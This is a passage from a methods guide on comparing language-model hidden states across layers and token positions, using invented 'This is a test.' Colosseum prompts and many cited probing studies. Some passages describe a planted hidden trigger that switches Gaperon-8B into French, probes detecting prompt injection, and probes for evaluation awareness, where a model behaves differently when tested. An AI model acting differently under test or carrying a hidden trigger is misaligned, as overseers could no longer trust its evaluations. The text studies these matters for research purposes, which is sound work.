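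The safest course is to report both raw distance and centred cosine, along with a baseline from the same layer. For the Colosseum prompts, the baseline could be the distances between many pairs of unrelated prompts. If the test and plain states are further apart than 5% of those pairs at layer 10 and 40% at layer 20, the gap has grown relative to the baseline.

### The peak layer moves with the prompt

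Many studies report the layer where a score is highest and describe the concept as located there. *From Associations to Activations* shows how much the highest-scoring layer can depend on how researchers obtain the hidden states. It asked eight models to pick, from a list of 16 words, the two most related to a cue, and used each model's choices to estimate the similarity between any two of 5,000 nouns. At each layer, it then correlated those similarities with the centred cosines between the nouns' hidden states.

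Three of the four methods for obtaining the hidden states used a single fixed prompt, such as "What is the meaning of the word" followed by the noun. With these, the correlation peaked at around 30% of the network's depth, or about layer 10 in a 32-layer model. The fourth method averaged each noun's states over 50 natural sentences, and the peak moved to around 72%, or layer 23. All four methods used the same models, nouns and choices.

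The study suggests that averaging over natural sentences mixes a word's senses and topics, which dilutes the signal about the word itself. This is plausible, but the design cannot isolate that effect because the fixed prompts differ from the natural sentences in three ways, any of which could have moved the peak. The fixed prompts put every noun at the same index and after the same words, while both vary in the natural sentences, and only the natural sentences involve averaging over contexts.

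Research on emotions produced an open disagreement of this kind. Tak and colleagues (2025) located emotion concepts in the intermediate layers, and Palma and colleagues (2025) located them in the early ones. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, suspected that the prompts and datasets were responsible. They trained a probe at every layer to identify one of six emotions from the last token's state, and varied the instruction that accompanied the text. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of Twitter messages, with layers numbered from 0 to 31, the results were:

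| Prompt | Highest accuracy | Layers where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 57% | 3, 4, 6 and 7 |
| Instruction to identify the emotion | 81% | 25 to 27 |
| Longer version of that instruction | 58% | 5 to 9 |
| Instruction with examples | 78% | 24 to 26 |

The longer instruction is a control that differs in length from the prompt with examples by only one token. Because it did much worse, Maheswaran and Desarkar conclude that length alone does not explain the effect of adding examples. In the same rows, rewording and lengthening an instruction without changing its intent moved the peak by about 20 layers.

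Without an instruction, accuracy stays between 51% and 57% from layer 3 to the last layer, so the location of the peak means little. A slightly different sample of messages might move it to another layer. The role of the last token also changes between prompts. Maheswaran and Desarkar note that without an instruction, the last token's state may not contain information about the emotion at all, so a low score there could mean that the information is at another token.

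### An early-layer effect that came from blank spaces

Other studies disturb a group of layers and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. If disturbing the early layers does more harm on mathematics than on ordinary prose, compared with disturbing the late layers, researchers may conclude that the early layers specialise in mathematics. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested whether such a result could come from the tokens being predicted, called target tokens.

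They compared solutions to school maths problems from the dataset GSM8K with Wikipedia articles from Wikitext. In either the first or the last third of the layers, they replaced each hidden state with a blend of 80% of itself and 20% of the average state at the same layer and position. Damage D is the resulting drop in accuracy, and the quantity of interest is

[D(early, maths) − D(early, articles)] − [D(late, maths) − D(late, articles)]

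A positive value looks like early-layer specialisation for mathematics. The main test scored the model's prediction against the token three places past the visible text, which is unusual because models learn to predict the next token. Whitespace made up 8% to 10% of the targets in the maths solutions and under 3% in the articles, because the tokenizers often treat the space before a number as a separate token.

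| Targets included | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace only | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |
| Whitespace only, matched for position | +0.447 | +0.791 | +0.626 |

Removing whitespace changes the value from positive to negative in all three models. The value was positive because disturbing the late layers made the models predict a single space at 70% to 91% of positions in the maths solutions, whatever the real target was. This raised accuracy on whitespace from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. The formula subtracts the damage caused by disturbing the late layers, so this accidental improvement looks like evidence for the early layers.

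The last row of the table shows a test of whether position could explain the whitespace result. In the Qwen sample for this test, about 67% of the whitespace targets in the maths solutions came in the second half of the text, compared with 48% in the articles. Li and colleagues divided each text into ten equal stretches and computed early damage minus late damage for the maths solutions in each stretch. They averaged the ten values, weighting each by the articles' share of whitespace targets in that stretch, and subtracted the articles' own value. The results come from a separate sample of 200 texts per dataset, and their 95% intervals are all far above zero (for Qwen, 0.395 to 0.496). So the position of the spaces does not explain the whitespace effect. The matching covers relative position only, and the words before each space still differ.

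The unequal share of whitespace is only part of the explanation. If both datasets are reweighted to the maths solutions' mixture of targets, the estimates stay positive, at +0.021, +0.051 and +0.045. With the articles' mixture, they are −0.012, −0.012 and +0.007. Neither mixture is the correct one, so the results for each type of token are more informative than any reweighted total.

Li and colleagues found a second problem when they tested ordinary next-token prediction with a different disturbance, which blends in states from another text. Content words showed a small positive effect in five models, from +0.009 to +0.015. But the undisturbed models already predicted far more of these words correctly in the maths solutions than in the articles (88% against 39% for Qwen), so the disturbance could remove more correct predictions there. If the early disturbance removes 93% of correct predictions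 and the late one 90%, the gap between them is about 0.026 for the maths solutions and 0.012 for the articles. The difference between those gaps produces an effect of +0.014 without any specialisation. After Li and colleagues adjusted for the share of words that each model already predicted correctly, all five intervals included zero.

The result also depends on the strength of the disturbance. With this second method, the overall next-token estimate for Llama was +0.013 when the blend contained 5% of the other text's state, −0.031 at 10% and +0.025 at 15%. A claim about early and late layers based on one strength might not hold at another.

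### Choosing a layer without inflating the result

The simplest protection is to choose the layer before looking at the results, using an earlier study or a rule such as two-thirds of the network's depth. If the earlier study used a different kind of prompt or read hidden states from a different kind of token, its layer may be a poor choice.

If there is no good reason to fix the layer in advance, the researcher can choose it on one set of prompts and test it on another. All versions of a prompt should go into the same set, so that the Colosseum test prompt and its plain counterpart are not split between choosing and testing. Anything estimated from the data, such as the average state used for centring, should come from the first set alone. *From Associations to Activations* follows this rule in a regression that predicts hidden-state similarities, using 80% of the words for fitting and 20%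 for testing. Raw distance is a bad criterion for choosing the layer, because the growth in vector length favours late layers whatever the prompts contain.

Choosing the best layer and reporting its score on the same data exaggerates the result. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 70% at each of 32 layers and the researcher tests it on 100 prompts. Chance variation has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, so if the layers varied independently, the highest of the 32 scores would average about 79%. Scores from real layers are correlated, which reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it.

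The researcher should also plot the score at every layer, with an interval around each value, and repeat the plot for each prompt. Readers can then see whether one layer clearly scores highest or whether, say, twenty layers score about equally well.

A significance test has to account for the number of layers tested. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/32 ≈ 0.0016. When neighbouring layers have similar states, this still limits false positives but is stricter than necessary. Li and colleagues did not adjust their intervals for multiple tests, which hardly affects the whitespace result but makes their smallest effects less certain.

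A permutation test takes the correlation between layers into account:

1. Shuffle the labels "test" and "plain" within each pair of prompts, using the same shuffle at every layer.
2. Repeat the whole analysis at all layers and record the highest score.
3. Do this 1,000 times, and count how many of the recorded scores are at least as high as the real maximum.
4. Add one to the count and divide by 1,001 to get the p-value.

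If the researcher also tried several distances or token positions, each shuffle has to repeat that search. Four distances at 32 layers give 128 opportunities to find a high score. A small p-value then means the states differ between the two sets of prompts by more than the search would produce by chance. It does not show that the mention of a test is responsible, because the five extra tokens still accompany the label at every layer.

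## Matching token positions

After choosing a layer, the researcher has to decide which tokens' states to compare. A token after the inserted sentence can be matched to a token in the other prompt by role or by index, but not by both. The researcher has to hold one fixed and measure how much the other matters.

### Where to read

*PoolBench* (2026), which compares ways of turning a text's hidden states into one vector, defines 19 of them. Four are especially useful for comparing prompts:

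| Where to read | What it holds fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | Access to the whole prompt | Index, and sometimes the token and its role |
| Last token of a named phrase, such as "Colosseum" | Role, and the token if the phrase is the same | Index |
| Last token of a marker added to every prompt | Token, role and the words just before it | Index |
| Average over several tokens | No single position | Number of tokens and mixture of words |

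The hidden state at a named phrase is useful for studying what the model represents about one entity, but it contains no information from later text. If a name spans several tokens, only the state at the last of them can contain information from the whole name.

The input format determines which symbol is the last token. For example, a researcher might enter "Is the Colosseum in Rome?" as raw text in one condition and pass it through a chat template, which adds markers around each speaker's turn, in the other. The last token is then a question mark in the first condition and a template symbol in the second, and a probe could distinguish the conditions from that difference alone. A researcher can check for this by training the probe on last-token states at layer 0. In a rotary model, identical tokens have identical states at that layer, so above-chance accuracy means the last tokens differ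 between conditions.

Reading hidden states at a fixed template symbol avoids this problem within one model. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tests whether an AI agent's hidden states reveal that its input contained a planted malicious instruction. It always reads them at the "post-assistant token", whose position varies with each model's chat template. A comparison between models would therefore still involve different tokens.

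Adding the same marker to the end of every prompt gives a similar fixed position without a template, and it leaves all earlier states unchanged. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) added such a suffix when probing for malicious inputs and tested the probes on datasets left out of training. The suffix raised mean AUROC for every type of probe, by 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. A content-free suffix with the labels A and B came within 0.3 points of one that named the intent, so most of the gain does not depend on telling the model what to look for. The gain could come from the uniform ending or from the extra tokens of computation that any suffix provides.

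### Very large values at the first token and some delimiters

A few tokens have hidden states so unlike the rest that including them can decide a comparison. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, named the values responsible. They count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size in its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is around 2,600, against a median of 0.2. The values occur in the same two coordinates whatever the text, but the tokens that carry them depend on the model:

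- In GPT-2, MPT and LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them.
- In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break has them too.
- In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also occur at other delimiters, such as commas, and at some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

Both Colosseum prompts end in "of", so a last-token reading in Mixtral could include one of these values. The researcher should check whether this happens in both prompts, only one or neither.

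The model depends on these values. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their averages over many texts changed almost nothing. They therefore work like constants, and a researcher can leave them out of an analysis as long as they stay in the running model.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how the values arise. They found that the feed-forward part of one or two early layers produces an output in each affected coordinate k of approximately

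output(k) ≈ λ(k) (s · x)²

Here x is the normalised state that enters the feed-forward part, λ(k) is a large constant, and s is a direction that all affected coordinates nearly share. Multiplying the dot product s · x by ten multiplies the output by a hundred. Because the coordinates nearly share s, they rise together and keep nearly fixed ratios.

The first token attends only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt and turns its state towards s. The states of full stops and line breaks can also turn towards s, because many early attention heads give most of their weight to the current token. Whether a token produces the large values depends far more on being first than on which token it is. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced them when placed first, but rarely did so later in the text.

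The middle layers add little to these coordinates, so the values persist until late layers add values of similar size and opposite sign. Converted from the paper's numbering, which counts the two parts of each layer separately, the layers are:

| Model | Number of layers | Values appear at | Values cancel at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
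| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the values appear at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. They traced the values mainly to the feed-forward part of the layer, with the normalisation just before it controlling their scale. Qwen3-4B adds no special start token, so its first token is an ordinary piece of the prompt. But after layer 7, that token's state pointed in nearly the same direction for every input they tried.

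Not every model or delimiter behaves this way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7B model with an extra normalisation after each part, which cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports nothing unusual about boundary tokens in these coordinates, with a median size of 0.71 compared with 0.73 for content tokens. Plotting vector length by token position at the layer under study shows which tokens need separate handling in a given model.

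### How one token can dominate an average

Hidden states that share the large values have a cosine similarity close to 1, regardless of their other contents. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports very high similarity among three such tokens in a speech-recognition model built on Llama. One token was at the start of the input, and the other two were about 20 positions later.

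Averaging hidden states over a whole text can let a single token dominate the result. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of concepts by averaging over all their tokens. At first, almost every pair, including random pairs, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 because one early token dominated each average. The researchers then excluded the first position and all special tokens.

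The same token can also make a difference in prompt length look like a difference in content. Suppose the first token of both Colosseum prompts has a value of 2,600 in one coordinate, and all other tokens have values near zero there. The average in that coordinate is 2,600/11 ≈ 236 for the 11-token plain prompt and 2,600/16 ≈ 163 for the 16-token test prompt, a difference of about 74, even though the first token's state is identical in both. If the remaining coordinates of each average form a vector of length 30, and these two vectors are at right angles, the cosine similarity between the full averages is still about 0.98. The prompts would look very different by raw distance and almost the same by cosine similarity, and both measures would mostly reflect the first token.

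Subtracting a common average state does not fix this, because the gap of 74 remains. The researcher should leave out the first token and any other token whose hidden-state vector is extremely long or short, using the same rule in both conditions. A sudden fall in similarity over the last few layers also needs checking, since it may only mark the point where the large values cancel.

### Last token, average or maximum

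Even without extreme tokens, an average over the full test prompt includes the states at "This is a test." Those five states would change the average even if the model ignored the sentence afterward. To find out whether the sentence affects later processing, the researcher should average only over the later words that both prompts share.

For a linear probe, averaging the scores of all tokens gives the same result as scoring the average state:

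(1/T) Σ w · h(t) = w · [(1/T) Σ h(t)]

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the version that scores each token before averaging, which shows where in the text the score comes from. Text length affects the result in both versions. If the five tokens of the test sentence score 3 each and the other eleven score 0, the average is 0.94. Adding ten more tokens that score 0 reduces it to 0.58.

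Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but introduces the opposite bias. If token scores were independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 11 would average about 1.59 and the highest of 16 about 1.77, so the longer prompt would score higher on average without containing any signal.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared all three methods in Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. They tested whether a direction could separate true from false answers and positive from negative reviews. The table gives the AUROC of the last-token reading and the change under each alternative:

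| Task and model | Last token | Highest score | Average state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

After correction for multiple tests, the highest score was significantly worse in all six cases. The average was significantly worse for truthfulness in Llama and Gemma, and its small gains on sentiment were not significant. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging doesn't harm sentiment results because sentiment is expressed throughout the review.

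For the highest score, Sadeghi and Becker estimated the direction from last-token states and then applied it to every token. The losses in the table for that score therefore show only that a direction found at one position may work badly at others. A direction estimated from all tokens might have done better, but they did not test one. The comparison for the average is fairer because they estimated a new direction from the averaged states.

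Other tasks favour other methods. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in text. The last token worked best for environmental topics and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics, although this study took the maximum of each coordinate separately. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that averaging over 128 generated tokens aligned representations better than reading the last one.

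### Rewrites that change only the tokens

Two texts with the same meaning can have different tokens at the position where the hidden state is read. *TokDrift* gives many examples from program code. For instance, adding a space after the dot in ".factorial" changes the tokens from ".factor" and "ial" to "." and " factorial". The program still does the same thing, but one model's translation of it changed from wrong to right.

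The study applied 24 naming and spacing rules to nine models. On average, a naming rule changed whether the output was correct in 9.3% of the affected samples, and a spacing rule did so in 8.3%. The effect was larger when the rewrite changed how the tokenizer split a name. For the largest DeepSeek model, the figures for naming rules were 10.8% when the split changed and 6.6% when it did not.

The layer-by-layer comparison described earlier covers Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Cosine similarity started near 0 and rose in the middle layers, except for two spacing rules, where it stayed low. One rule adds a space inside an empty pair of brackets, and the other adds a space between a closing bracket and a dot. Both were among the rules that most affected the models' outputs.

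Hidden states at unrelated tokens become similar when they share a few large coordinates, so the usual rise in similarity between two versions of a prompt does not by itself show that the model represents them as having the same meaning. Comparing each rewritten stretch with an unrelated stretch that ends in the same kind of token would show how much of the rise is specific to meaning.

*TokDrift* also subtracted the middle-layer hidden states before each rewrite from those after it. In a two-dimensional plot, the differences from naming rules and spacing rules formed clearly separate groups. A purely typographic change can therefore shift hidden states in a consistent direction.

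### Hidden states contain place and expected length

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, examined how positional information develops across layers. Like Song and Zhong, they averaged hidden states at each position, over about 32,000 texts. In versions of the small model TinyLlama, only about the first four positions had distinct averages after the first layer. By layer 7, the averages differed at every position.

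Positional information seems to spread from the first few tokens. In the version with rotary encoding, Dong and colleagues removed from the attention parts whatever distinguished the first four positions from the overall average. The position averages after index 256 then had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with the originals. Doing the same to positions 4 to 256 left the similarity at 0.99. Removing the text-specific part from the first four tokens also had little effect. The later averages therefore depend much more on the presence of those early positions than on the words in them.

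Hidden states can also predict how much text is still to come. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes on the last prompt token to predict the length of the reply, before the model had written any of it. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B on the maths problems of GSM8K, the average errors were:

| Prediction based on | Average error in tokens |
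|---|---|
| The median length, for every prompt | 58.7 |
| Prompt length and word frequencies | 50.5 |
| Hidden state at the last prompt token | 42.3 |

Surface features of the prompt could therefore provide about half of the probe's improvement over the median. Even the best possible prediction from the prompt would be off by roughly 30 to 35 tokens, because the model's replies to the same prompt vary in length.

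A second probe read every token of the reply and predicted how many tokens remained. On the same dataset, its error was 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for counting down from the first probe's prediction. In a control, probes trained on shuffled lengths did almost as badly as predicting the median.

Matching the last token does not control for the expected length of the answer. If a model gives longer answers when a prompt mentions a test, a probe for test awareness may partly be detecting the length of the coming answer. Adjusting for the actual length could remove the effect under study. Asking questions with one-word answers in both conditions works better because it leaves little room for the expected lengths to differ.

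Hidden states at the same token index in two replies can be at different distances from the end. The 50th token is near the end of a 60-token reply but near the beginning of a 500-token reply. Researchers can match both the distance from the start and the distance from the end only when the replies are equally long.

Merzouk and colleagues also found that the probe's predicted remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens when Qwen3-4B generated "Wait". It fell by 0.7 at other tokens matched for position and for the probe's accuracy on that reply. The rise may reflect a higher internal estimate of the work remaining, or the probe may be responding to the token "Wait" itself. The matching did not cover token identity, and Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge they cannot separate the two explanations.

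### Aligning prompts of different lengths

Haklay and colleagues distinguish full and partial alignment as ways to pair tokens by role. Full alignment uses one template in which each slot has the same number of tokens in every prompt, so each index always has the same role. Partial alignment pairs only selected roles. For sentences like the one about John and Mary, earlier researchers had picked out five roles by hand, including the person who receives the object, the two mentions of the giver and the final token.

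The schemas mentioned earlier extend this to whole prompts, whose labelled stretches, or spans, can have any length. For "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", one span is the subject, which is "war" here but could be "Black Plague" in another example. Haklay and colleagues automated the work with a language model:

1. The language model writes three schemas from different samples of the dataset and combines them into one. If that schema fits less than 80% of the sampled prompts, the process starts again.
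2. The language model assigns the tokens of every prompt to spans.
3. A program discards any prompt whose spans are out of order or in which a token does not belong to exactly one span. If this removes more than 10% of the dataset, the attempt has failed.

These checks catch invalid divisions but not wrong ones, such as a subject span that ends one word too early, so a person should inspect a sample. The choice of spans also matters. In the year sentences, the schema written by people separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, while the language model's schema kept all four together. The language model made the same split as the people after the researchers told it which tokens most affected the studied model's output.

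Combining positions within a span can hide effects that point in opposite directions. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections inside GPT-2 small by importance twice, first letting positive and negative scores from different positions cancel and then preventing it. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% for rankings made with one method on different samples. Averaging hidden states over a span can hide opposing effects in a similar way, so it helps to examine the separate tokens too.

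A schema also requires both prompts to have the same spans in the same order. "This is a test." has no counterpart in the plain Colosseum prompt, so the researcher has to include it in a larger span, such as "instructions", or add a matching sentence to the plain prompt. The landmark and the final "of" then align by role, but their indices still differ unless the two sentences have the same number of tokens. Patching states between the prompts requires the same pairing.

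### Filler, padding and truncation

A researcher who wants to match index as well as role has to change one of the prompts:

| Method | What it makes equal | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Filler text in the shorter prompt | Number of tokens, and index if placed correctly | Content and style |
| Padding with a correct mask | Only the size of the stored array | Nothing |
| Padding that the model can attend to | Number of tokens | Adds symbols that ordinary text does not contain |
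| Cutting the longer prompt | Number of tokens | Removes content and may change the last token |

Padding tokens let a program process prompts of different lengths together. The model should ignore them, so they do not help to match positions. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a programming error stops the model from ignoring them, in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, even small amounts of padding shifted the hidden states, and padding also weakened the models' safety behaviour. The shorter prompts in a batch get the most padding, so the same error would add to the difference between test and plain prompts. Running a few prompts alone, without padding, and comparing their hidden states with those from the batch will reveal the error.

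Padding on the left can cause a second error in GPT-2. If the program counts the padding when it numbers the tokens, every real token receives the wrong position vector. In a rotary model, shifting every position number by the same amount has no effect beyond rounding error, because the distances between tokens stay the same.

Cutting text can make the last token depend on the text's original length. Sadeghi and Becker kept the first 120 words of each review. A longer review may stop mid-sentence, while a shorter one usually ends with a punctuation mark. If negative reviews tend to be longer, the type of last token becomes partly confounded with sentiment. Filler is usually the best of these methods because the researcher can vary its wording and measure its effect.

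### Measuring the effect of a shift

To measure how much the move from index 11 to 16 could contribute, the researcher can move the phrase "The Colosseum is in the city of" with text that has nothing to do with testing:

1. Write test and plain prompts about many landmarks and divide the landmarks into two groups.
2. In the first group, average h(test, 20, 16) − h(plain, 20, 11) and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction v.
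3. In the second group, replace "This is a test." with neutral sentences of five tokens, such as "Lunch is at noon." or "The sky was grey."
4. For each neutral sentence, compute v · [h(neutral, 20, 16) − h(plain, 20, 11)] and average over the landmarks. Do the same for the test sentence.

Suppose the test sentence moves the state by 6.0 along v, and twenty neutral sentences move it by 4.0 on average, with a range from 3.1 to 4.8. Then about two-thirds of the movement occurs with any short sentence in that position. The remaining 2.0 is specific to "This is a test." and could come from its meaning or just its wording. This estimate also favors the test sentence, because v was derived from prompts that contained it.

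Repeating the test with neutral texts of 10 and 20 tokens helps to separate the effect of length from the effect of adding a sentence at all. If the movement stays near 4.0, the number of tokens matters little and the added sentence itself is probably responsible. If the movement grows steadily with the number of tokens, length or token index is the more likely cause.

The neutral text should go where the test sentence was, after "Complete the sentence." In a model without a start token, putting it at the very start would give its first word the very large values and make "Complete" an ordinary later token. The shift should also begin at the same index as in the original comparison. Position affects attention scores most near the start of the text, so a shift from index 100 to 105 would not show that a shift from 11 to 16 is harmless.

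## Writing control prompts

In the invented example above, "This is a test." moved the state by 6.0 along v, compared with about 4.0 for neutral sentences. The extra 2.0 could come from the claim that a test is under way, from the word "test" or from something else about the sentence. To find out which, the researcher needs control prompts, which share an incidental feature with the test prompt, such as the word "test", but lack the property under study.

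### A set for the Colosseum prompts

Each text in this set follows "Complete the sentence." and has five tokens, counting every word, symbol and line break as one token, so the final "of" is always at index 16.

| Kind | Inserted text | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One word changed | This is a list. | Length, index and the frame "This is a" |
| One word changed, "test" kept | Life is a test. | The word "test" |
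| Neutral, equal length | Lunch is at noon. | Any added sentence of five tokens |
| Same tokens, scrambled | is test This a. | The words without their order |
| Paraphrase | You are being assessed. | The exact wording |
| Same content, other format | # Mode: test (then a line break) | The form of a sentence |

The last two control prompts keep the claim that a test is under way, so they should move the hidden state about as far as the original sentence does if v reflects that claim.

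Suppose "Life is a test." moves the hidden state by 5.8 and "You are being assessed." moves it by 4.1. Then the word "test" produces nearly the whole effect, and announcing a test without that word moves the state barely more than a neutral sentence does. If the two numbers were swapped, the claim that the model is being tested would be the better explanation.

Changing "test" to "list" gives the closest match, but "list" is often followed by an enumeration, which "test" is not. Also using "game", "note" and "chat" keeps the result from depending on a single replacement word. The header "# Mode: test" needs its own control, "# Mode: list". The two headers and the two corresponding sentences then form a two-by-two design that crosses content (test or list) with format (sentence or header).

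Long instructions are harder to match in length by hand. *StateSwap* pads its two kinds of instruction to the same number of tokens and ends every prompt with a newly added token that had no meaning in training. The final token and its index are then the same for both kinds, although the shorter instruction contains more padding.

Running identical prompts under both labels is also a useful way to measure noise. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, did this with 120 harmless prompts while studying how often models comply with requests. The compliance rates under the two labels differed by 0.14 percentage points on average and by at most 0.83 points, or one prompt in 120.

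### How finely to scramble

A scrambled control keeps the tokens and the length but changes the order. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used one in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* to study Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a hidden trigger during training. The trigger is three Latin words (nine tokens) that make the model switch from English to French.

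The researchers took English prompts and added either the nine-token trigger, the same tokens in random order, or nothing. The model preferred French after 98% of the triggered prompts and 12% of the scrambled ones. The median logit difference between French and English words was +5.5 with the trigger, −0.5 with the scrambled tokens and −0.7 with nothing added. The triggered and scrambled prompts contain the same tokens and have the same length, so neither the tokens themselves nor the length can explain the gap. The unaltered prompts differ from the triggered ones in both respects, so they could not have ruled out either explanation on their own.

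When Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the trigger's three words but kept the tokens within each word in order, four of the five new orders still worked at least 96% of the time. The fifth, a complete reversal of the words, worked 70% of the time. For this trigger, the order of tokens within a word therefore matters much more than the order of the words.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) also used two levels of scrambling, in a study of how a text's hidden states vary together with those of the answer that follows. The study measured how much this link strengthens in the later layers. Ordered text scored 0.228 higher than fully shuffled text and only 0.120 higher than text shuffled in blocks of four tokens, although the confidence intervals for the two differences overlap.

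Scrambling can also be uninformative in the earliest layers. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) measured how similarly different models arrange the same sentences, by correlating the distances between sentences in one model with those in another. The correlation was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 for paraphrases, 0.22 for scrambled sentences and 0.21 for shuffled lists of their content words. At the first layer, though, scrambled sentences were almost the same as intact ones, and they diverged only with depth.

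Wu and Khosla averaged the hidden states over each sentence, so we should expect a scrambled control to match the original at layer 0. The average of a set of token vectors doesn't depend on their order, and adding position vectors doesn't change this because the scrambled sentence uses the same positions. The two averages can differ only after attention has started to combine the words.

In "This is a test.", every word is a single token, so scrambling the tokens is the same as scrambling the words. If "is test This a." moves the state as far as the original, v may respond to the words alone, or the model may still infer from them that a test is under way. If it moves the state less far, the disorder itself may be responsible. To remove the general effect of disorder, the researcher can scramble a neutral sentence in the same way and compute

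[h(test) − h(scrambled test)] − [h(neutral) − h(scrambled neutral)]

with all four states at layer 20 and index 16. This assumes that disorder has about the same effect on both sentences.

### Being tested or looking like a benchmark

Differences in prompt format have caused the most trouble in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Safety researchers want to measure this ability because test results are misleading if a model behaves differently when tested. They often train a probe to separate benchmark questions from messages people sent to a chatbot. But benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as a question followed by four lettered options, so the probe could succeed by detecting the layout.

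Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this by varying context (evaluation or deployment, meaning ordinary use) and format (benchmark or casual) separately:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual | First messages from ShareGPT conversations |

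MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, ShareGPT is a collection of conversations with a chatbot, and MuTual is a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogues. The language model DeepSeek-V3 sorted the ShareGPT messages by the kind of reasoning they required and rewrote those that fitted a benchmark format. It was instructed to keep the original task and not to mention an evaluation.

Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. To match the lengths, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each range. This left 1,076 prompts in each of these two sets.

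Devbunova then saved the last token's state from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained two kinds of probe. The standard probe learned from benchmark questions and ordinary user messages only. The paired probe learned from all four sets, so that format no longer predicted the label. At layer 24, they classified the following shares of prompts as evaluation:

| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | User messages | Rewritten user messages |
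|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Rewriting user messages in benchmark format raised the share that the standard probe classified as evaluation from 0% to 94.5%. The other layers gave almost the same results. DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote user messages in an academic tone without changing their layout, and the probe classified almost none of those as evaluation. This second rewrite is a good control because it rules out formal style and machine rewriting in general as causes of the increase.

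The first version of the rewritten prompts understated the effect. DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes filled in an answer, for example after "Answer:", and the standard probe classified only 55–70% of those prompts as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the leaked answers, the figure rose to 94–95%. A prompt that already contains its answer looks less like a benchmark question, and it may end in a different kind of token, which matters for a probe that reads only the last token. A control prompt can therefore hide an effect by introducing another difference.

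### The paired probe may detect the source

In Devbunova's study, all the deployment prompts come from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts do. Context is therefore aliased with source, as reasoning type was in the study by Sahoo and colleagues, so the design cannot show that the paired probe learned to recognise context, as Devbunova concludes. The probe's test prompts were a random fifth of the same four sets, so a probe that recognised ShareGPT's topics and phrasing would have scored just as well.

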